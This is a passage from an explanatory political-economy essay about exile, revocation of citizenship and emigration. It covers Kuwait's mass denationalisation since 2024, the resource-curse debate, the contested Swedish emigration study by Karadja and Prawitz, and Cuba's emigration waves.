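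The exiles' taxes seem to have had little to do with their banishment. Britain wanted to be rid of criminals and the cost of guarding them. Nicaragua's 222 exiles included former heads of its main business federation, and Viktar Babaryka, whom Belarus expelled in December 2025, had run a large bank before he tried to stand against Lukashenko. People like these almost certainly paid more in tax than they cost, and neither government has tried to expel its pensioners or its unemployed. The two governments gave up the revenue because they feared what these people might do in politics, and Nicaragua recovered some of the money by seizing their property.

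### The opposition afterwards

Both rulers are still in power, and neither faces an organised opposition at home. Banishment does not fully explain this. Belarus closed at least 1,220 civil society organisations between 2021 and 2025, and Nicaragua had suppressed its protests years before the plane left for Washington. Expulsion removed leaders from movements that the police had already broken. Even after the expulsions, Nicaragua still held at least 77 political prisoners in October 2025, according to Human Rights Watch, and the arrests had spread to some of the government's own supporters.

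Exiles can do things that prisoners cannot. Tsikhanouskaya, who fled Belarus in 2020, argues with foreign governments about sanctions. After Solzhenitsyn's expulsion, foreign radio broadcast his account of the labour camps to Soviet listeners. Exile is often both a relief and a loss for the prisoners. In New Eastern Europe's *Released but not free* (2026), Ales Bialiatski, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom Belarus expelled in December 2025, describes his crossing as a border between captivity and freedom.

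Yet distance weakens most exiles. Divergentes' *Defending Human Rights in Exile* reports that Nicaraguan human rights workers abroad have less money, are under more personal strain and censor themselves. When the newspaper Confidencial interviewed exiles about the government's reach abroad, most would speak only anonymously because they feared for their families. In June 2025, Roberto Samcam, a retired army major and critic of Ortega who had lost his nationality, was murdered in Costa Rica. Investigators had not linked the killing to the Nicaraguan government by that September, but it was at least the fourth violent attack on exiles in recent years.

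The trouble governments take over exiles suggests that exiles still matter to them. Belarus opened criminal cases against 365 people who had protested in European cities on the day of its 2025 election. Lukashenko said that he had told his intelligence officers to photograph them, that their relatives still lived in Belarus, and that they wanted to come home one day. The UN Group of Independent Experts documented one case in which police arrested an exile's nephew, sent the uncle a picture and gave him two days to think about it. He did not reply, and they let the nephew go.

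## Kuwait strips tens of thousands of their citizenship

Nicaragua has taken the nationality of about 450 people, most of them critics of its government. Kuwait, a monarchy on the Persian Gulf with about 1.5 million citizens, has taken it from more than 70,000 since March 2024. Some were critics too, but the largest group were women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. Kuwait's government gets most of its money from oil, so it lost almost no revenue by revoking their citizenship.

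### How a state shares out its oil money

Rentier states usually pass some of their resource income to their citizens through public jobs, housing and cheap fuel and electricity, and tax them lightly or not at all. A new citizen is therefore mainly another person with a claim on that income, rather than a future taxpayer as in a country funded by taxes.

Kuwait is close to the pure case of a government that gains nothing from its residents. In the financial year 2024/25 it received 19.4 billion dinars from oil, about 32 times the 0.6 billion it received from taxes and fees, according to Al Majalla's *Kuwait's budget deficit shrinks without public spending cuts*. (A dinar is worth about $3.25.) For 2026/27 the government expected 12.8 billion of its 16.3 billion dinars in revenue to come from oil, as The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait approves 2026/2027 budget; deficit set to surge to 9.8 billion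 dinars* reports. It planned to spend 26.1 billion, with 76% going to salaries and subsidies, according to Zawya, a business news site. Those two items come to about 12,800 dinars per citizen, or almost $42,000, though some of the salaries go to foreigners.

The state doesn't rely much on its citizens' labour either. At the end of 2024, foreigners made up 69% of the population, according to official figures in Arab Times' *Kuwaitis make up 31% of population* (2025). They do most of the work in private firms, while Kuwaitis hold 78% of government jobs.

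### From a hotline to a new law

Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah became emir in December 2023. Four days later, in his first speech to parliament, he complained about how citizenship had been handled. He dissolved parliament in February 2024. On 4 March the government withdrew the citizenship of eleven people, including the exiled founder of an Islamist party. Voters elected a new parliament in April, but the emir dissolved it on 10 May, before it had met, and suspended parts of the constitution.

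The government said it was looking for people who had forged their papers or secretly held a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. According to the fullest account of the campaign, New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, it had trouble finding them, so in March 2024 it opened a hotline for informers with the slogan "Every citizen is a guard". Some Kuwaitis blackmailed others by threatening to inform on them. One man had registered a boy who worked for him under his dead son's name. After the man died, his other sons demanded thousands of dinars from the former employee to keep quiet.

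In December 2024 the government allowed investigators to use "modern scientific methods", which a later decree defined to include DNA tests. Anonymous sources told New Lines Magazine that officials had taken samples by force. If a man's DNA did not match his family papers, he lost his nationality, and so did everyone who had obtained theirs through him.

The government also revoked the citizenship of people who had acquired it lawfully. Previously, a foreign woman who married a Kuwaiti could become a citizen if she gave up her own nationality. The government ended this route and cancelled the citizenship it had granted to wives since 1987, according to *'Stateless overnight'*, an AFP report in The New Arab. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that tracks decrees in the official gazette, estimated that 31,703 of these women lost their citizenship between 12 December 2024 and 8 February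 2025. People who had received citizenship for services to the country also lost it, including doctors, footballers and the pop singer Nawal al-Kuwaitiya.

Decree-Law 52, published on 13 April 2026, made much of this permanent. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) describes its main terms. The decree defines Kuwaitis "by origin" as those whose families lived in the country before 1920 and stayed until December 1959. A woman naturalised through marriage loses her citizenship if she is widowed or divorced and has no children. Decisions about nationality are now sovereign acts, so courts cannot review them. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) notes that naturalised citizens and their descendants may not vote or stand for election. In July the government closed the naturalisation route altogether, according to ADHRB's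 *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*.

### How many people

The published totals differ by a factor of six or more, partly because they count different things.

| Who gives the figure | Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | May 2025 | over 37,000 | People in official announcements since August 2024 |
| Interior minister | August 2025 | close to 50,000 | Everyone since the campaign began; treatment of dependants unclear |
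| Newsroom Initiative | April 2026 | 71,059 | Cases in the official gazette |
| Campaigners | late 2025 | up to 200,000 | An estimate of everyone affected |
| An anonymous Kuwaiti academic | April 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | An estimate that includes dependants |

Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile* is the source of the campaigners' figure and also reports that the government stopped announcing regular totals in September 2025. The tracker's count is the most useful because anyone can compare it with the gazette.

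The highest estimate, which is possible but unproven, would mean that between 16% and 19% of Kuwaitis had lost their nationality. The children of a Kuwaiti man are Kuwaiti through him, so they normally keep their citizenship when their mother loses hers. If none of the 31,703 wives had dependants who lost citizenship, the estimate would require the other 39,000 or so people in the tracker's count to have had an average of four to six such dependants each. Some decrees revoke the citizenship of a man and of his children and grandchildren, but nobody has published the family records needed to check the estimate.

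The campaign was still going on in December 2026. The gazette listed 1,266 people in one batch in late April, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Issues 6 Decrees Revoking Citizenship from 1,266, Including Dependents* (2026), and The National reported another 2,192 in June. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reported at least 415 more in October. Later lists were much shorter. Arab Times' *35 Individuals Lose Kuwaiti Citizenship Under Article 11* (2026) reported 35 names in November, and its *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported 33 on 6 December. Added to the tracker's count, these batches bring the number of people named to about 75,000, including any whom the government has reinstated.

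### What they lose, and whether they go

Lama, a grandmother originally from Jordan, told AFP that she learned she was no longer Kuwaiti when her card payment for an exercise class failed because the bank had frozen her account. A retired civil servant went without her pension for more than six months. Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, explains that people without a valid identity card can lose access to banks, schools, hospitals, jobs and telephone services. Those stripped of citizenship must hand in their Kuwaiti documents, sign a supposedly voluntary waiver of their nationality and find another within a year.

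Many cannot do that. Some wives had been citizens of the Soviet Union, which no longer exists, according to the rights group DAWN. A woman called Layla had given up Saudi nationality in 2004. When she asked for it back, the Saudi authorities refused, saying Kuwait had to deal with the consequences of its own decision. Kuwait has not joined the 1961 convention against statelessness. It already had around 100,000 stateless residents, the Bidoon, whose families it left out of its first register of citizens.

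The government has since restored part of what some people lost. In August 2025 the social affairs ministry promised foreign-born wives the same benefits as citizens if they cooperated with the authorities, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). Arab Times' *Women and Noble Deed Holders Regain Kuwaiti Privileges* (2025) reported that the cabinet approved similar treatment a month later for people naturalised for their services. Women with government jobs keep their salaries and leave entitlements but cannot hold supervisory posts, according to Gulf News' *Kuwait approves full employment entitlements for female government workers stripped of citizenship*. These measures do not restore the right to vote or a passport. The interior minister has said a woman gets her privileges back only if her security file is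 clean.

There seems to be no count of how many have left. Officials deported one divorced woman, Iman, to Egypt after she spoke publicly about getting her citizenship back, and her children stayed in Kuwait. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Regression of rights escalates amid wide, ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities* (2026) warns that wives who have been abroad for more than six months without regaining their old nationality may be unable to return. But the government does not make everyone leave. In September 2026 it began offering residence permits of up to ten years to former citizens who had obtained another nationality, according to GDN Online's *Kuwait grants 10 year residency for those who lost citizenship*.

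A stateless person will also struggle to leave, because few countries admit someone without a passport. In Clark and colleagues' game, the government lowered E, the value of leaving, when it took the benefit.

Kuwaiti rulers have reversed such decisions before. They took citizenship from several opponents after the protests of 2011 to 2014, then restored it to some of them in 2017, 2018 and 2023, according to The New Arab's *Who truly belongs?* (2026). The preacher Nabil al-Awadi regained his citizenship in 2018 and lost it again in April 2026.

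### Money, ancestry and votes

The financial explanation is that Kuwait wants fewer people to support. The interior minister has said that the new law would prevent abuse of welfare benefits (Sergie, 2026, *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*). The country has run deficits for much of the past decade. Andrew McIntosh of Salam, a rights group, told Middle East Eye that the campaign was partly a way to maintain welfare and public jobs without ruining the economy. The war on Iran has made the shortage of money worse by cutting off most of Kuwait's oil exports, but the campaign began two years before the war.

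If 70,000 people each stopped receiving the average 12,800 dinars, the state would save roughly 0.9 billion a year, or 9% of the deficit it planned for 2026/27. If 250,000 people did, it would save about 3.2 billion, or a third of the deficit. The real saving must be far smaller, because the government has promised to keep paying benefits to the wives, who are the largest group. It also withdrew the citizenship of Mahmoud Haidar, a billionaire investor, according to Gulf media cited by Al-Monitor. A government concerned only with money would hardly have made either decision.

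Money helps explain why citizens didn't object at first. Many Kuwaitis welcomed a crackdown on people they saw as fraudsters taking benefits meant for others. When a fixed sum of oil money supports all citizens, each can expect a little more if some lose their citizenship.

Nativism, the belief that only the old families are truly Kuwaiti, better explains who lost their citizenship. In 1920 the townspeople built a wall against tribal raiders, and the law still uses that year to separate original Kuwaitis from the rest. In 2009 a television channel named after the wall accused Bedouin citizens of being Saudis who wanted Kuwait's wealth. Such views were then marginal enough that the government closed the channel. By March 2025 the emir was promising to return Kuwait to its native people, free of "impurities". That month a Saudi interviewer suggested to the interior minister, Fahad Yusuf al-Sabah,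 that the campaign might reduce the number of Kuwaitis. "Let the population be whatever it will," he answered, as long as it consisted of people whose fathers and grandfathers had lived there since ancient times.

A minister who needed taxpayers, workers or conscripts could not easily say that. His answer shows that he cared more about the population's ancestry than its size, but not that he wanted it to be smaller.

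Another motive may be to weaken the opposition in parliament. Most naturalised citizens are Bedouin, who became the core of the opposition after gaining political rights. In 2017 a coalition of tribal and Islamist members held nearly half of the 50 seats, according to Weiner's *The Politics of Kuwait’s Bidoon Issue* (2017). Giorgio Cafiero, who runs a consultancy on the Gulf, told AFP that the leadership might want a smaller, more manageable electorate. Jadaliyya, a magazine on the Middle East, also describes an attempt to reduce the number of citizens on political and security grounds, and notes that the government has targeted exiled, tribal and Shiite dissidents. In May 2026 the government took citizenship from an exiled critic's father and brothers, according to *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026) by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights.

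Votes cannot be the whole explanation either, because the government could have removed naturalised people from the electoral roll without cancelling their citizenship. Decree-Law 52 now does this to naturalised people who are still citizens. One young Bedouin man also told New Lines Magazine that he did not think the campaign targeted his community.

But the campaign also affects the politics of people who have so far kept their citizenship. Another young man, whose family had broken no rules, said yes when asked whether he could wake up the next day and no longer be Kuwaiti. The government can restrain its citizens by threatening to take away their citizenship, which reverses Hirschman's account of citizens restraining a government by threatening to leave. Former members of parliament would criticise the campaign only anonymously.

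### The prince who wanted more citizens

Some of the naturalisations that the emir wants to correct were irregular, and a member of his own family was responsible for many of them. The constitution requires a majority of parliament to approve the crown prince. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who hoped for the post, faced a parliament with a strong opposition of urban Arab nationalists. He registered large numbers of Bedouin as citizens by origin so that they could vote and stand for election. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975, and the number of Bedouin members of parliament rose from 14 to 23.

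Jaber al-Ali never became crown prince, but his efforts show that a politician in a rentier state can want more citizens. They brought in no taxes, but he wanted their votes, so L, the value of keeping them, was high for him even if each one cost the treasury money.

Citizens became valuable to the rulers again after Iraq invaded in 1990. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, the ruling family and the opposition agreed to unite for the country's liberation and restore the suspended parliament. The rulers thought wider political rights would strengthen Kuwait's standing abroad if another crisis came. A 1994 law reclassified the children of naturalised citizens as Kuwaitis by origin, and women gained the vote in 2005. Many of the Bedouin families whom Jaber al-Ali had enrolled as loyal voters later supported the opposition, which made their citizenship a problem for the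 rulers.

Kuwait depended on oil income in 1975, 1994 and 2024. Its rulers wanted more voters in the first two years and fewer in the last, so oil income alone cannot explain how they treated their citizens. It did mean that they could strip tens of thousands of people of their citizenship without losing much revenue. One country's history cannot show whether oil makes governments less accountable in general.

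### Oil and accountability elsewhere

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the general claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money tax less and hand out more, they spend more on security forces, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of work and education that tend to lead people to demand a say in government.

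Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that this compares Kuwait with Denmark, which differ in much besides oil. They instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found that this was generally not the case, and some results suggested that resources helped democracy. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears in the same data after the 1970s, when governments took over foreign-owned oil industries and began to keep most of the profit. This is a good answer, because a ruler can't fund a government with profits that go to a foreign company, but it leaves only a few decades of evidence, much of it from one region.

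Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, suggests why an average across countries might show little. He adds a small elite to Clark and colleagues' game. A ruler controls a benefit worth 1, which he can keep, give to the elite as favours, or give to ordinary citizens as public goods such as schools and fair courts. As in the original game, the citizens get it only if the ruler depends on them and they have a credible exit threat, which for Wiens includes backing a rival. Wiens adds that the elite must either have no such threat or be worth less to the ruler than the citizens.

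Suppose both groups could move elsewhere, and the ruler values the elite's support at 3 and the citizens' at 2. The elite gets the benefit, although the citizens would get it if they were the only group. Oil money lowers the value of the citizens' support, because the ruler no longer needs their taxes.

Oil money also affects whether a ruler will accept limits on his power. A ruler who needs people's support may have to give them a parliament, because they would otherwise have no reason to trust his promises. A ruler with oil money has less need to offer one. But if citizens already control the government when the money arrives, they can make it spend the money on them. In Wiens's account, oil therefore preserves the institutions a country already had, and a study that averages over both kinds of country may find no effect.

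The evidence for this is mixed. Wiens cites work by himself and colleagues in which resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic but did not endanger existing democracies, while Ross's later research found harm in both. Kuwait also fits the model only partly. It gained an elected parliament in 1963, well after it began exporting oil, although the model makes this unlikely. But emirs closed that parliament in 1976, 1986 and 2024, so it never firmly limited them.

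Norway had been a democracy for generations before drillers found a large oilfield in its waters in 1969. Its government puts the oil income into a fund and normally spends no more than the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. That supports Wiens, but Norwegians still pay high taxes, so their government has never had to decide how to treat people whose money it did not need.

Alaska comes closer to that situation. Oil supplied most of the state's revenue for decades, and in 1980 the state abolished its income tax. It also put part of the oil money into a fund that has paid a yearly dividend since 1982 to almost everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. Newcomers reduce everybody else's share, as they would in Kuwait. The state at first planned to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, which would have given someone who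 had been there from the start $1,050 and a recent arrival $50. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Alaska could not rank its citizens by how long they had lived there.

In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend by about half, and legislators have often set it below the old formula since. But Alaskans can vote these officials out. The state also cannot reduce the number of claimants by taking away anyone's citizenship, because the federal constitution makes every American who settles in Alaska a citizen of the state.

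## Swedish emigration to America and the people who stayed

About 1.3 million people, a quarter of the population, left Sweden between 1860 and 1920, mostly for the United States. Swedish landowners and mill owners needed the people who were leaving, unlike Kuwait's rulers, who could do without many of their citizens.

Poorer Swedes had little say at home. Wealthier people had more votes in local elections, and in 1905, 1% of the rural population held as many votes as the other 99%. Only men could vote for parliament until 1921, and the rules excluded about a fifth of them for reasons such as owing taxes or receiving poor relief. Employers could fire workers who joined a union, evict them from company housing and blacklist them.

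Politicians worried about emigration from the start. In an 1882 survey, most county governors called it bad for the country. They proposed making it harder to leave and giving people reasons to stay, such as small plots of land. Employers did not want the plots to be too large. In 1904 the agriculture minister discussed in parliament whether the state should help a farmer buy enough land to live on, or so little that he would still have to work for someone else. Others feared a shortage of conscripts. Britain had restricted emigration at the Highland landlords' request, but Sweden never did. In 1913 a public commission recommended political reforms to persuade people to stay.

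### Late frosts and two ports

*Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, by the economists Karadja and Prawitz (2019), is the best-known attempt to measure what emigration did for those who stayed. They compared nearly 2,400 Swedish municipalities, using parish registers and shipping companies' passenger lists that record 1.1 million emigrants from 1867 to 1920.

Comparing places with many and few emigrants could mislead. A harsh employer might drive people abroad and also crush the local union, which would hide any benefit from emigration. Karadja and Prawitz therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that made people leave but had no other connection with later politics.

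Their instrument combines frost with distance to a port, because frost during the bad harvests of the 1860s gave people a reason to emigrate and a nearby port made the journey cheaper. Using temperature records from 32 weather stations, they counted the months in the growing seasons of 1864 to 1867 that had unusually many nights of frost. They measured each municipality's distance from Gothenburg or Malmö, the two ports that handled more than 95% of emigrants.

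Frost and proximity to a port might each have changed local politics directly, frost for example by bankrupting the parish. To allow for this, the method measures the gap between frosty and milder places near the ports, measures the same gap far from the ports, and uses only the difference between the two. A one-standard-deviation increase in the instrument raised emigration by about 14% over the following decades. Frosts outside the growing season, which did not damage crops, had no such effect. The increase lasted because emigrants sent for their relatives, and up to half of all travellers used tickets prepaid by someone in America.

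### Unions, votes and poor relief

The table shows how doubling emigration would affect a municipality. Every figure except turnout uses the estimates in Karadja and Prawitz's *Emigrationen till Amerika och den svenska arbetarrörelsen* (2018), a summary of their study. Some of the effects they describe are larger than those in the table because they treat a doubling as one full unit on their logarithmic scale, when it is about 0.69 of a unit.

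| Outcome | Average municipality | Effect of doubling emigration |
|---|---|---|
| Members of unions or the Social Democratic Party, 1900–1920 | 1% of residents | +1.6 percentage points |
| Took part in the general strike of 1909 | 1% of residents | +2.2 points |
| Left-wing share of the vote, 1911–1921 | 25% | +8.3 points |
| Turnout, 1911–1921 | 60% | about +5.5 points |
| Spending on poor relief, 1919 | 2.76 kronor a head | +0.77 kronor |
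| Chose an elected council, 1919 | 2% of municipalities | +3.3 points |

These effects are large but imprecise. Karadja and Prawitz's margins of error allow for an increase in membership of 0.7 to 2.5 points, and an increase in the left's vote of anywhere from under 2 to about 15 points.

The strike is a good test of whether union members were committed to the movement, because strikers gave up wages and risked their jobs. Employers had locked out thousands of workers to force down pay, and the unions responded by calling between 200,000 and 300,000 workers out on strike. The unions lost, and a socialist newspaper then urged workers to emigrate.

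The last row of the table concerns how rural municipalities governed themselves. Until 1919 they made decisions at public meetings, which few people attended and where those present voted openly on many matters. From that year, municipalities with more than 1,500 inhabitants had to elect a council, while smaller ones could choose whether to. A municipality that switched had to keep its council for at least five years, so the change was hard for local notables to reverse.

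Spending on poor relief is the best evidence that the rich made concessions. Karadja and Prawitz found that municipalities with high emigration spent more on it in 1918 too, when a wealthy resident could still cast up to 40 votes and the wealthy paid most of the tax. They cannot rule out other explanations, but the higher spending is unlikely to reflect more old people needing help, since these municipalities had slightly younger populations.

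### How a way out could make organising safer

Karadja and Prawitz think emigration helped mainly by giving workers somewhere else to go. A man with a brother in Minnesota risked less by joining a union, because he could leave if his employer fired him. Unions in Stockholm taught English and helped members emigrate, and the main Social Democratic newspaper reported on jobs in America.

In the mill town of Ljusne, the main employer, Count Walther von Hallwyl, owned all the buildings and forbade his workers to organise. In 1906 the local Social Democrats sent the king an angry telegram. The company fired the leaders, and the police warned others that they would lose their homes if they continued. More than a hundred workers emigrated rather than give in. One fired organiser remarked that, oddly, there were only two places in the world for them, America or Ljusne.

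National press coverage of the departures badly damaged the count's reputation. When the plant closed the next year, the company announced pensions for its older workers, perhaps in response to the bad publicity. But the people who left never won the right to organise in Ljusne, so in the game between a citizen and a government, they correspond to the citizen who protests without success and then leaves.

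Several other findings fit this explanation. More people left for America from places with strong links to it in years when American incomes were further ahead of Swedish ones, so emigrants were following opportunity as well as family. Fewer people moved from these places to other parts of Sweden. Farm wages rose faster in counties with more emigration, although there were only 23 counties to compare.

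The rival explanations fit the evidence less well. The effect on membership remains even if none of the emigrants would have joined, so it cannot be explained only by the departure of people who were less left-wing. High-emigration places gained industrial jobs, which unions depended on, but membership was also higher per industrial worker. Karadja and Prawitz found no sign that free churches and temperance lodges grew too. Both had strong American connections and should have grown if returning emigrants and their letters had spread American ideas.

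### The dispute over the frost

Per Pettersson-Lidbom, an economist at Stockholm University, rejects the whole result. Pettersson-Lidbom (2020) argued that the data omitted about 30% of Swedish emigrants and that the study failed to separate emigration from other differences between places. He reported that correcting any one of the problems he identified made the relationship disappear. His final critique, summarised in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), objects to the control variables, the treatment of clustered data and the measure of emigration.

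The unrecorded emigrants probably matter least. Suppose that frost near a port went with two extra union members per thousand residents and 10% more recorded emigrants. If emigration actually rose by 20%, each extra emigrant had half the effect that the study implies, but frost near a port still went with two extra members. Bad emigration data can distort the size of the effect, but they cannot create the link between frost near a port and union membership, because that link is measured without counting emigrants.

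The objection about controls is more serious because it concerns the link itself. Gothenburg and Malmö were large cities as well as ports, so people fleeing a bad harvest might have moved there for good instead of sailing. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), an earlier draft of the final critique, faults the study for ignoring this internal migration. Pettersson-Lidbom also wanted to compare only municipalities that share a weather station, to account for every lasting difference between the areas around different stations.

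In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom’s “Exit, Voice and Political Change”* (2020), Karadja and Prawitz reply that such a comparison discards much of the variation they need. Neighbours assigned to the same weather station have the same recorded frosts, and they often lie at similar distances from a port. Finding no effect under those conditions could mean that there was none or that the study had too little information to detect one. They report that their results hold with more flexible controls for frost and with different regional comparisons, and that two further tests show no bias from missing emigrants.

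Clustering is a problem because if municipalities around the same weather station had the same frosts, their results partly repeat one another, and the study has closer to 32 independent observations than 2,400. Karadja and Prawitz grouped their data by station and also tried several other methods. Most of their results held, but the one on elected councils became less certain under a method designed for small numbers of groups. Pettersson-Lidbom maintains that valid methods overturn the findings. The 2020 reply came two years before his final critique and does not settle this point.

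The link between emigration and the labour movement is therefore plausible but unproven, and the effect sizes in the table deserve little confidence. Karadja and Prawitz also found that high-emigration places still voted further left in the elections of 1998 to 2014. They interpret this as evidence of lasting political culture, but the instrument could equally reflect some permanent difference between places.

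### Scarce labour and new machines

Some of the evidence that emigration made Swedish labour more expensive does not depend on the frosts. In *Mass Migration and Technological Change* (2022), Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz cite an estimate by the economic historians O'Rourke and Williamson that emigration raised the wages of low-skilled workers by about 12% between 1870 and 1910. Another historian, Ljungberg, attributes at least a third of the rise in low-skilled farm wages to emigration.

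Higher wages could come from a shortage of workers or from the stronger bargaining position of those who stayed. Karadja and Prawitz found that by 1890 high-emigration municipalities did not have significantly smaller populations, because fewer people moved elsewhere in Sweden and women had more children. A lasting shortage of people therefore cannot explain much of the increase in wages. A temporary shortage of workers might, since the additional children took years to reach working age. Employers could also have paid more because they worried that the remaining workers would leave.

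Employers could respond to emigration by paying more, treating workers better or buying machines. Using the same disputed frost instrument, Andersson and colleagues found that 10% more emigration led to about 6% more patents. Farms in high-emigration areas also employed fewer unskilled workers and used more horses, which pulled the new mowing machines and binders. Harvesting and threshing machines reduced the need for manual labour by at least 60%.

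The threat of leaving can encourage employers to reduce their need for workers, which weakens the threat for those who remain. In Sweden, those who remained still had some bargaining power because manual jobs outside farming increased. Many of the new factories were in the countryside, where former farmhands could reach them.

The American South was a similar case, where most of the people leaving could not vote. Karadja and Prawitz cite the economist Robert Margo, who concluded that the threat of black families moving away limited how far local governments could discriminate against them in school spending. White landowners depended on those families' labour.

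### Italy and Moldova

Emigration had the opposite effect in Italy, according to a study by Anelli and Peri (2017) that Karadja and Prawitz cite. Many Italians, especially the young, left during the long recession that began in 2008, and Anelli and Peri found that their departure held back political change. Towns that lost more people had smaller shares of young, female and university-educated politicians.

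One reason for the difference is that most Swedish emigrants could not vote, while young Italians could vote and stand for office. Local supporters of change in Italy therefore lost a possible voter or candidate each time a young person left. The Swedish emigrants were younger than the rest of the population but otherwise much like it. Another reason is that Italy had high unemployment, so an employer with many applicants had little reason to improve his offer because one of them had moved to London.

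Emigration also changed politics in Moldova, but in a different way. Barsbai and colleagues (2017) found that emigration to Western Europe contributed to the Communist government's electoral defeat in 2009. Many other Moldovans had gone to Russia, and the study compared the two destinations. Emigration to either place reduced the labour supply at home, so scarce labour alone would not explain why the destination mattered. Emigrants in the West could tell their families how elections, courts and public services worked there, and their families could take this into account when they voted.

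The money emigrants send home makes the outcome harder to predict. It may free a family from depending on a local official or employer, but it may also reduce the pressure on a government to look after that family. Studies have found both good and bad effects on political institutions. Remittances probably mattered less in Sweden, where they came to under 1% of national income, than in the poorest countries today, where they exceed 4%.

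### Why the destination was not enough

Lansdowne's Irish tenants and Swedish farmhands could both sail to New York. Swedish landowners lost workers when the farmhands left, while Lansdowne saved money when his tenants did. The open American border therefore gave bargaining power only to the farmhands, because Swedish landowners wanted their labour.

The need for residents could come from outside the government. The Swedish state wanted conscripts, but most of the pressure to keep people in the country came from employers, who also had great influence in parliament and local government. If employers had not needed workers, the discontented would have left on the same ships and the people in power would have lost nothing.

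Karadja and Prawitz note that Sweden's farms and early factories relied heavily on labour, whereas many modern autocrats live on natural resources and so have less economic reason to respond when people organise. They add that a large enough movement might still force change in a crisis. The government would then be giving way to protest, and the chance to emigrate would have helped only by making the movement less dangerous to join.

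## Cuba and Venezuela let millions go

A government that fears its discontented people can use emigration as a safety valve. Some of those who might have organised protests go abroad, and the rest may be easier to rule. Cuba's Communist government has opened its borders during several crises since 1965, and more than seven million people have left oil-funded Venezuela, mostly since 2015. Both governments stayed in power, but it is harder to show that they did so because people left.

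### Three openings in Cuba

Regular flights from Cuba to the United States stopped during the missile crisis of October 1962, dividing many families. In September 1965 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans with relatives in America could leave if the relatives fetched them by boat from the port of Camarioca. About 3,000 people left this way before the two governments agreed on an airlift, the Freedom Flights, which carried roughly 260,000 more by 1973. The United States welcomed them as refugees from a Cold War enemy.

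Castro's government called the emigrants *gusanos*, or worms, and took their homes and belongings. Many people who applied to leave lost their jobs and had to do farm work while they waited. But the government stopped men of military age from leaving and delayed people whose skills it needed, so it valued at least some of the people who wanted to leave.

The next opening began at the Peruvian embassy in Havana. In April 1980 six people seeking asylum drove a bus through its gates, and a Cuban guard died in the shooting. Peru refused to hand them over, so Castro withdrew the guards, and within days more than 10,000 people had crowded into the grounds. He then opened the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 people had left by October, many in boats that relatives had sent from Florida.

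At a May Day rally, Castro said of the emigrants, "We don't want them, we don't need them." Officials called them scum, organised mobs to abuse them outside their homes, and put some prisoners and psychiatric patients on the boats. Cuba later agreed to take back 2,746 people whom the United States considered unfit to admit. They were about 2% of the emigrants, so the label "scum" did not fit most of the others.

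By 1994 Cuba had lost its Soviet subsidies, and its economy had shrunk by about a third in four years. People began hijacking ferries to reach Florida. On 5 August thousands protested on the Havana seafront. Castro blamed Washington for encouraging illegal departures and ordered his coastguard to stop preventing them. About 35,000 people left on rafts and small boats. In September the United States promised to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year, and Cuba promised to stop the rafts.

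Cuba then had no protest of that size for 27 years. This is the best evidence that letting people leave reduced unrest, but the rafters were only about 0.3% of the population and almost certainly did not include everyone willing to protest. The government also legalised farmers' markets that autumn, which put more food on sale, and its police remained effective. The American visas may have mattered more than the rafts, because people who hoped to emigrate legally had a reason to stay out of trouble while they waited.

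### The exodus since 2021

On 11 July 2021 people protested in dozens of Cuban towns over shortages, blackouts and the lack of political freedom. Police arrested more than a thousand, and courts sentenced some to over 20 years in prison. That November Nicaragua, an ally of Cuba, stopped requiring visas from Cubans, who could then fly there and continue overland to the American border. Cuba's government let them leave, though nobody has shown that it asked Nicaragua to drop the requirement.

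The Cuban demographer Juan Carlos Albizu-Campos estimates that 1.79 million people left Cuba between October 2021 and April 2024, according to Diario de Cuba's *ONEI* (2026). That is far more than left in the earlier openings combined.

| Departure | People who left | Approximate share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Camarioca and the Freedom Flights, 1965–1973 | 263,000 | 3% |
| Mariel, 1980 | 125,000 | 1.3% |
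| The rafters, 1994 | 35,000 | 0.3% |
| October 2021 to April 2024 | 1.79 million | 16% |

The last figure is uncertain. Albizu-Campos puts the population at 8.03 million at the end of 2024, while the official figures imply about 9.75 million. The official count includes anyone who spent at least 180 days of the past year in Cuba, so it can include people who live mainly abroad. But even the official population fell by well over a million in three years, and the statistics office counted another 245,264 emigrants in 2025.

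Cubans kept taking to the streets, over blackouts in October 2022 and over food and electricity in March 2024. In June 2026 protesters reached Communist Party offices in Havana and Santiago, as Diario de Cuba's *'Que acabe Trump de meter una bomba'* (2026) reports. On 7 July residents across Havana banged pots and shouted for the lights to come back on, according to CNA's *Protests break out in Havana as Cuba struggles to restore electricity* (2026). Cuba's largest exodus did not bring the quiet that followed its smallest, though there might have been more protest if nobody had left.

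### Venezuela and the voters who were abroad

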